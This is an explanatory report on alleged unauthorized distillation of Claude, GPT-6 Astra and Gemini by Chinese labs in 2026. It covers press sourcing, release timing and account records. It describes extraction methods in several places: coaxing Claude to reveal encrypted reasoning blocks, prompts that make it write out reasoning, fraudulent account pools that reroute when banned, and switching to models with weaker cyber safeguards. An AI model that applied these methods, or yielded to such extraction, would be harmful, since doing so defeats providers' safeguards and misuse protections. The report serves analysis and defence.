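# The reported shift of Chinese distillation from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026

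## Background: distillation, hidden reasoning and the companies involved

Distillation trains one artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies routinely use it on their own models. It led to disputes between American and Chinese companies because a developer can also distill a competitor's model without permission, by sending it a large number of requests and training on the answers.

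On October 12, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Sixteen days later, The Information published *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*. It reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). If both accounts are right, Anthropic's defenses may have sent distillers to OpenAI, but the distillers may also have simply wanted the newest strong model and would have switched anyway.

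### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer prompts one model and uses its outputs to train a different one, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate in April. Researchers like the method because it produces good training data automatically, and a model's quality depends heavily on the amount of such data.

The term once meant something narrower. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. An outsider cannot do this with a commercial model, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because the company does not hand over the necessary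 information. The outsider has to make do with the text. Training then adjusts the student so as to make this sum as small as possible:

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens the teacher generated, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given everything before it. The sum shrinks as the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's text.

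In an invented example, a user asks the teacher to fix a Python function that should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n but returns 45 for n = 10. The teacher first writes a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while it works through a task. The trace might read: "45 is the sum of 1 to 9, so the loop stops one number early. `range(1, n)` leaves out n. Changing it to `range(1, n + 1)` gives 55, which is correct." The teacher then answers with just the corrected line. A distiller stores the prompt as the input and the trace plus the answer as the target, which together form one training record. Training on many such records makes the student more likely to respond to similar prompts with this kind of trace and then this kind of answer. A distiller who has only the answer can still make a record, but it will contain the corrected line without the steps for finding the fault.

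Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also describes prompts that distillers used to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, and others that had it produce tasks for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on its scores.

A lab with a large collection of Claude or GPT transcripts still has a good deal of research and computing to do. Lambert notes in Interconnects that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to foresee. Reinforcement learning at scale also has to run on the student's own attempts, and generating those takes up most of the computing.

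### An ordinary technique and its disputed use

Labs distill their own models mainly to get smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same February 2026 post in which it accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of abusing it. A distilled model can even outperform the original. According to Lambert, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Other companies also defend the technique openly. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to conflate legitimate model development with unauthorized data acquisition. Meta and Microsoft were among the co-signers. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Meta drew attention to its use of distillation when it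 released its Muse Glimmer model in August.

The American labs object to how some competitors obtain the outputs and what they use them for. Their terms of service have long barred customers from distilling a model to compete with it. That rule alone has had little force. Lambert recalls that academics and builders of open models in the United States used to worry about it, but that nobody took action against the smaller ones. The Chinese cases, as the labs describe them, also involve false accounts and customers in countries where the product is not for sale, so Anthropic reserves the term "distillation attack" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale.

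It is less clear whether such a campaign breaks any law. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law has a clear, usable definition of distillation, and that this is why US companies chose to lobby rather than sue. The labs call the practice "illicit" or "adversarial" distillation. "Unauthorized distillation" is the safer term, since it means only that the company whose model was distilled did not agree to it.

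Distillation is seldom recognizable from a single request. Anthropic published an approximation of a typical distillation prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

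Distillation appeals to Chinese labs partly because US export controls limit the advanced processors they can buy. Lambert argues that a lab with more money than processors can use a foreign model to get more computing power. Distillation is also not prohibitively expensive. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives a list price of $50 per million output tokens for OpenAI's Astra and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Lambert says his team used 20 billion tokens for one stage of training its open model Olmo 3. At that list price, 20 billion output tokens would cost about $1 million, plus a smaller charge for the prompts.

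### Why labs hide the reasoning

Anthropic believes distillers want a model's reasoning trace more than its answer, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The company explains in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that general reasoning ability drives performance on nearly every task, so a student model that acquires it can improve even on subjects the collected exchanges barely touch. OpenAI compared student models on coding and defensive security work and found that those trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

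Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, since it justifies keeping the traces private. But it fits the conduct that Anthropic describes. Several Chinese labs went to considerable trouble to recover the reasoning behind final answers, even though the answers themselves were readily available. One lab sent more than twelve thousand test requests to learn which wording would work.

The large American labs therefore withhold their models' reasoning traces. OpenAI does not show them by default. Google's Gemini models showed theirs at first and then stopped, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Anthropic shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning. Its programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to Claude, returns the full trace only as an encrypted "thinking block".

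Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that in a long conversation, the customer's software sends the whole history back with each new request: the earlier messages, the standing instructions, the list of tools and the thinking blocks. Claude needs the blocks to continue its earlier reasoning. The customer stores and returns them but cannot read them. Because Claude can, a distiller could get it to print a block's contents by editing the conversation that came before the block. Many of Anthropic's later defenses address this problem.

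Hiding the reasoning also affects honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the trace often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. When less of the trace is visible, a faulty process can run longer before anyone notices.

### The companies and the resellers between them

Anthropic is based in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) was among the first reports of its distillation accusations that February. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. DeepSeek is the Chinese startup whose low-cost chatbot shook the AI industry in 2025 (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. The Information described its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters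 (the numbers adjusted during training), as the largest open-source model in the world.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is part of Anthropic's complaint, because any abilities these models gain by distilling Claude become available to everyone. Anthropic argues that its safeguards against misuse do not transfer with those abilities.

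Neither company can become a Claude customer, because Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. OpenAI also restricts access. *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* quotes a February memo in which the company told a US House of Representatives committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been used to get around its restrictions, including through third-party routers that masked where requests came from. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA described a wider gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that bypass geographic limits on American models.

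A proxy service resells access to an American provider's models. It opens accounts with the provider, often using false identities and stolen payment cards or access keys, and sends its customers' requests through those accounts. The customer in China deals only with the reseller. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread its traffic across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

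Some people use such services for purposes other than distillation. One relay that Anthropic examined had more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application. Their conversations can still end up as training data, because operators often save and sell them without the users' knowledge. A lab can therefore train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude a request, which makes it harder to tell from account records which labs have distilled which models. These resellers also tend to carry several American models, so a lab that buys through them may be able to switch teacher models with little effort.

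### The models and their dates

Several of the models have confusingly similar names. In order of release:

- Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), June 9, 2026. The date is that of the general launch, which Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.
- Kimi K3 (Moonshot), July 16, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.
- Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), on sale by September 3, when Willison compared its price with Astra's.
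- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get it first, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers "in the coming days".
- Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), September 22 in the United States. Wallstreetcn carried the launch story just after midnight on September 23, Chinese time.
- DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 1017, October 17. This is an update of the weights of V4.1-Flash. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, dates the original to September 9, and DeepSeek (2026) announced it on September 10.
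- Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), October 23, the date in The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).
- Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), November, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The order of the releases limits which models could have been trained on Astra's outputs. Kimi K3 came out seven weeks before Astra, so public access to Astra cannot have contributed to it. The original V4.1-Flash came out about a week after Astra, which left almost no time to collect outputs, train on them and test the result. DeepSeek's October update came 44 days after Astra's first release and Kimi K3.1 Pro came 50 days after it, or slightly less counting from when ordinary API customers got access. Six or seven weeks is short, but long enough for a late round of training on another model's outputs.

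## The October 2026 press report and its sources

The claim that Chinese labs had turned to Astra comes from a single article in The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry. The article appeared on October 28, 2026, and by the next day outlets in countries including India and Thailand had repeated the claim.

### What The Information reported

The Information reported that demand for Astra had been strong since its release in early September, and that one growing group of customers was Chinese labs that wanted to extract the model's capabilities. The article named DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, The Information cited "people with direct knowledge of the matter" for the claim that both companies had "relied heavily" on Astra's outputs to train their latest models, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1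 Pro. Reuters added that both models had benefited from the distillation.

A lab can train on a large collection of another model's answers and gain little, so K3.1 Pro could have relied on Astra's outputs without benefiting from them. Measuring the benefit would require comparing it with a version trained without the Astra data, which Moonshot's researchers could do but an outsider could not. The word "outputs" is also vague, since it could mean final answers, summaries of the reasoning or full reasoning traces extracted by a lab. OpenAI's own tests suggest that student models learn more from full traces than from summaries.

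Coverage by multiple outlets does not make the story more reliable. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the story a "report" in its headline. The Thai news agency InfoQuest, in text carried by the news site RYT9, credited The Information in its first sentence. Neither added a new source for the central claim.

### Three claims that coverage ran together

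Later coverage could easily leave readers with a longer version of the story, in which Chinese labs used to distill Claude, Anthropic locked them out, and so the labs moved to Astra. The three claims in that version have different origins.

**Astra's outputs went into the two Chinese models.** This is The Information's own claim, and the agencies passed it on as such.

**Claude had been the main source before.** The Information's headline said that Astra "becomes" the top distillation target, which implies that another model held that position earlier, but it does not name one. The article's topic tags include Anthropic and Claude models, so Claude evidently came up, but InfoQuest's summary does not attribute any ranking of earlier sources to The Information. The support for the idea that Claude came first comes from Anthropic's account records. *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), published by the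 Chinese financial news site 金融界, reported that Anthropic in September attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

Those are large numbers, but "main source" is a comparison, and the coverage gave no matching count for OpenAI's models. There is also some evidence that the labs distilled from both American companies during the same period. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30. Hindustan Times noted that this campaign had begun in July. That was two months before Astra existed as a product, and the campaign overlapped with the period of Moonshot's Claude exchanges, so Moonshot may have been drawing on both companies all along. The press also continued to name Claude after October, and *Privée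 de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* (Guyot, 2026) gave both ChatGPT and Claude as examples on November 17.

As far as the article's opening and the agency summaries show, later coverage added the claim that Anthropic's safeguards caused the change. RYT9 mentions Anthropic's figure of a 90 to 99 percent reduction in its last paragraph, next to OpenAI's September accusation, as background on the wider dispute. A day later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) put the two events in one sentence, saying that the Chinese labs used Astra "after Anthropic tightened safeguards". The word "after" gives only the order of events, though most readers will also infer a cause.

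The order of events is also less certain than it appears. Anthropic published its figure on October 12, and DeepSeek released its update five days later, too soon for the announcement to have influenced the training. If the safeguards did cause DeepSeek to switch to Astra, they must have been reducing its supply of Claude data in September or early October. Establishing the order would require knowing when each safeguard took effect, which the October coverage did not report.

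### Responses and follow-up reports

According to RYT9, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented on the report as of October 29. Follow-up coverage through early December contains no confirmation or denial from any of them. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the report. A Chinese lab that had done nothing might still see no advantage in disputing an anonymous source, and OpenAI might not want to publicize that its newest model had been distilled.

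The most useful follow-up came from Reuters on November 26, because it had its own sources. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarized it for The Next Web. Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun to distill models from Google and Meta as those of OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work and that the latest Google and Meta releases were attractive substitutes. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026), wrote that Moonshot was finding it increasingly difficult to get training data from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

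This supports part of the October story. If OpenAI's models became harder for Moonshot to distill, Moonshot had presumably been distilling them. But Reuters described both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as becoming harder to distill by late November, and did not describe an earlier move from one to the other. The follow-up also concerned Moonshot, not DeepSeek, so the claim that DeepSeek used Astra still depends on The Information alone.

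Reuters found a similar complaint at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Z.ai had missed the November target for its GLM-5.5 model, and one of two people who described the delay partly blamed tougher distillation safeguards. Here too there was a competing cause. Since November 19, new American rules had required a license for data centers abroad that supply Chinese AI firms with more than a set amount of computing power, and one person said this could push the model into 2027.

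At the start of December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* itself tied a change of target to stronger defenses. It cited people with direct knowledge who said Chinese developers were rushing to extract capabilities from Google's latest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against similar attempts. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) added from the article that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, with request patterns that closely matched distillation by Chinese companies. *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cited, at second hand, two people familiar with the lab's internal discussions who said it was banning suspicious accounts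 and preparing further measures. Google had not commented, and The Information's article did not name the Chinese companies.

The December article fits the idea of displacement better than the October one does, because it includes a rise in demand that the provider itself observed. But The Information's December sources were talking about Gemini, so their account doesn't show that the same thing had happened between Claude and Astra in October. Google's models were also new. A headline beside InfoQuest's story on October 29 announced the launch of Gemini 4 Carbon and placed it ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AIAIAI.FYI rated the December story a "rumor", its label for a story from a credible outlet that cites unnamed sources, and counted one source for it.

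### Was six weeks enough?

Based on the release dates, DeepSeek had at most 44 days to use Astra, and Moonshot had at most 50. Neither lab is known to have published a training schedule, so the timing can only be checked against what each stage of training requires.

In Interconnects, Lambert describes distillation through a commercial API as a form of synthetic data, or training text that a model has generated. In principle, such text can be used in any training stage that uses text, limited by how much the stage needs and how long it runs.

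DeepSeek's July campaign against Claude gives a rough idea of how quickly a lab can collect a model's answers. It averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, or 12.1 million in 14 days. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the lab would have collected about 860 million tokens a day. The 1,000-token figure is a guess and would be low for long reasoning traces. The table applies the daily token rate to the main stages.

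| Stage | What happens | Could Astra's outputs have entered in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens, usually over months | No. Collecting one trillion tokens would take more than three years and cost $50 million at list price |
| Continued training | The finished base model trains further on a smaller, selected body of text | Possibly. The 20 billion tokens that Lambert's team used for one stage of Olmo 3 would take about 23 days to collect |
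| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate prompts paired with good answers | Yes. This stage needs far fewer examples and can finish in days |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to its scores | In part. Astra could write the tasks or grade attempts, but the student has to make the attempts |

The timing also rules out pretraining in DeepSeek's case. Its October version updated a model released about a week after Astra, so the base model was finished before DeepSeek could have collected much data from Astra. Moonshot's case is less clear. The name K3.1 suggests a revision of Kimi K3, which came out in July, but the version number alone doesn't establish how the model was trained.

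Fine-tuning fits a short schedule most easily, because a lab does not have to copy all of the teacher model's abilities. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to prompt and in what volume (CNAS, 2026). A team that wanted better coding, for instance, could spend two weeks collecting worked solutions to programming problems, a few days filtering out the wrong ones, and another week on training. It would still have two weeks or more for reinforcement learning and tests.

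For reinforcement learning, the quantity of text matters less. Anthropic describes distillers who used Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks, which would take less than a day at the July rate. The student model then has to attempt those tasks itself, which is the slow part. If the lab used Astra as a grader, it would need access throughout the run, and a wave of account bans could interrupt it. Bans would not affect tasks or answers the lab had already saved.

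In October, the two labs could also still use any Claude data they had collected between May and July, since Anthropic's new safeguards could not remove data already collected. K3.1 Pro could therefore have learned from both Astra and Claude.

The dates are therefore consistent with The Information's claim, but only if it is read narrowly. "Relied heavily" can apply only to the last round of training, which turned existing models into their October versions, because most of what the models learned came from training done before Astra was available.

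### How far anonymous sources can settle the matter

Reporters use a phrase like "people with direct knowledge" when they judge that their sources are in a position to know. The phrase doesn't identify where the sources work, which affects what they could know. An employee of DeepSeek or Moonshot could know which data went into a model. An employee of OpenAI could see suspicious requests and trace some of them to a company, but would normally have to infer what happened to the answers. A reseller could know who had bought access and little else. The sources may also have had their own reasons to talk. American labs have been pressing Washington to act against distillation, so an OpenAI insider might welcome the story, whereas someone at a Chinese lab would be admitting to the distillation.

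Still, the core claim deserves some weight. It is specific about companies and models and consistent with the dates. The later Reuters report, which had its own source familiar with Moonshot, suggests the same about that company. IBTimes UK was right to add that no public technical evidence had confirmed the allegations.

Reuters and InfoQuest gave no number of requests or tokens, so readers cannot tell from the word "heavily" whether Astra's outputs made up most of the fine-tuning data or a tenth of it. They also gave no list of accounts, which would have let OpenAI or an outside investigator check the link to each company.

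The most serious gap in the evidence for displacement is the lack of data over time. Suppose that one lab's weekly requests to Claude fell from ten million to half a million in the middle of September, and that its requests to OpenAI rose by several million the following week. That would look like displacement. If its requests to OpenAI had instead jumped on the day Astra opened to API customers, while its requests to Claude held steady for another month, the attraction of a new model would be the better explanation. In either case, the lab would be relying heavily on Astra in October, which is all that The Information's sources described.

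## Account records and official accusations: extraction from Claude, February to September 2026

Anthropic's account records show how many requests reached Claude, when they came and through which accounts. The October press coverage lacked figures of this kind. The company disclosed parts of these records in February, June and September 2026, and US officials added their own accusations. The records include two cases in which Anthropic watched a lab change models.

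### The February accusation

On February 23, Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, or about 1 percent.

All three labs targeted Claude's coding, tool use and "agentic" reasoning, the planning a model does while it carries out a long task by itself. Moonshot also targeted data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and in a later phase it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, so DeepSeek had reasoning to train on even though Claude's real trace stayed hidden. DeepSeek also had Claude produce censorship-safe versions of questions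 about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such subjects.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, though the evidence differed. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used metadata (technical details that accompany a request) to trace them to specific researchers at the lab. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product roadmap. The roadmap alone would be weak evidence, since several labs were building coding models at the time.

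Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic did not connect the move with any new defense. MiniMax apparently just wanted the better model, and a lab that moved to Astra in September could have had the same motive.

The comparison is imperfect because MiniMax stayed with one provider, and switching between Claude models takes little more than changing the model name in the request. Switching to OpenAI requires working accounts there. MiniMax did eventually have a way to get both companies' models. In September, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

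Anthropic also wrote in February that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviors on their own platforms. It did not name the partners. If they were rival labs, the Chinese companies were already distilling models from several American providers at once, but the partners could also have been cloud companies that resell Claude. Other companies' disclosures are clearer on this point. According to Just Security, Google's Threat Intelligence Group documented similar extraction attempts against Gemini, and Microsoft researchers had observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

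None of the three accused labs appears to have answered the February post publicly. Fortune (2026) called the alleged conduct a violation of corporate law, but the Anthropic statement it quoted mentions only the company's terms of service and regional restrictions.

### Alibaba in June and Kimi K3 in July

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned of "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns. He said they let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a later cable, the State Department asked American diplomats to raise the matter with their foreign counterparts and mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the labs Anthropic had accused in February. The Chinese Embassy in Washington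 had already denied the accusations, TechRadar reported, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated June 10 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which was due to hold a hearing on AI. According to a news report carried by the exchange operator Euronext, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 a day. The exchanges concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request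 for comment.

On July 22, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. "Information" could mean Anthropic's logs, an intercepted message or a source inside Moonshot, and these would deserve different degrees of trust.

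Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment. It acknowledged on its website that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, a gap that would be expected whether or not Moonshot had distilled those models.

On July 27, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, but did not name any. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement, noted that the ministry flatly rejected the charge while arguing that distillation is common in both countries.

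The ministry's most specific argument was based on the "extremely short interval" between the release of American frontier models and that of Chinese ones. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5's general launch. As with Astra and the October models, that leaves time only for the later stages of training. But according to Caixin Global, federal agencies later alleged that Moonshot used Fable data in those stages, for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

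### The federal advisory of September 8

The NSA, the FBI and CISA published joint advisory AA26-251A on September 8. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

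The advisory names the models each company allegedly used, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the fullest account. The agencies alleged that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, and CyberScoop counted 18 American models among Moonshot's targets. They said Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service and agentic work. Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agencies also said that StepFun used Claude and several GPT-5 variants through pools of employee accounts, and that MiniMax drew on Claude and Gemini and at one point tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

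If these details are right, five of the six companies were using both Claude and GPT models before Astra existed, and the sixth was using Claude and Gemini. It would then be too simple to say that labs left Claude for OpenAI in the autumn. A lab already using more than one teacher model can rely more on one of them without having to find a new one.

The agencies also described systems that would make such a change easy. Some companies ran central routing software that covered several models and providers and chose access routes partly by price. The Next Web reported that operators automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. Such software could in principle send requests to OpenAI as soon as Anthropic's defenses improved. But switching routes doesn't necessarily mean switching models, since a blocked request could still reach Claude through another reseller or cloud platform.

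SecureWorld's account of the advisory describes a campaign that fed the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and lists GPT-5 among the targets. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original version of either model. The list presumably includes later work.

It is also unclear how much of the advisory is independent of the companies' own claims. The agencies repeated MiniMax's 24-hour switch, taking it as a sign that the company was monitoring releases and had infrastructure ready. They also cited industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. These points were already in Anthropic's February post, so the advisory doesn't independently confirm them. Caixin Global reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had heavily championed the investigation. But the details about StepFun,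 which Anthropic had not accused in February, suggest that the agencies had additional sources.

The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they offered this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. CyberScoop went further, writing that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

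### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic published its own, larger set of cases that month. They cover seven Chinese labs, and the volumes are far above those of February.

| Lab | February post | September report | Daily average, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | About 250,000 |
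| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | – |

Alibaba's total of 151 million exchanges overlaps with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so the two figures can't be added. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million took place between June 6 and July 31, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily volume after the period covered by the letter, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to the company. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

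According to Anthropic, each of Alibaba's requests included a fixed prompt that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Anthropic said Alibaba saved the results, converted them into fine-tuning data and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

The exchange counts overstate how many training examples the labs obtained, because some of the traffic served other purposes. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Both labs also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by saving the encrypted reference that came with an answer, then getting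 Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

The relayed requests exposed customers' data to an American company, apparently without the customers' knowledge. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. A Russian IT operator's requests to DeepSeek contained live credentials for a government database. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's July denial was about distillation in general and came before these allegations.

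Anthropic's report gives little support to the government's charge that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic wrote that the misuse it found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except in one distillation case. It named Fable as a target only in Zhipu's case. The vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed in the ten-day period went to Opus. The charge could still be true, because Anthropic published only a selection of cases, the government may have had other information, and Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller without leaving its name in Anthropic's records. For now, the claim that Kimi K3 learned from Fable depends on assertions by Kratsios and the agencies.

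#### Zhipu's change of target

Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, had good reason to look for ways to save computing power. In February, Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reported that Zhipu had called for help with a shortage of computing resources.

In June, Zhipu ran a ten-day operation against Claude Opus 4.8 through 273 fraudulent accounts. It captured reasoning traces and sent them back to Claude for cleaning. This accounts for most of the more than 3 million exchanges Anthropic counted in that period. Later, before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu wanted to improve its cyber capabilities. Its researchers used public data on software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers needed a strong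 American model to solve the challenges.

Zhipu's employees first tried Fable, but its stronger safeguards against cyber misuse degraded the results so much that they gave up on it. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model. Anthropic wrote that they did so "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The other lab's model solved the challenges, while Opus mainly graded its answers.

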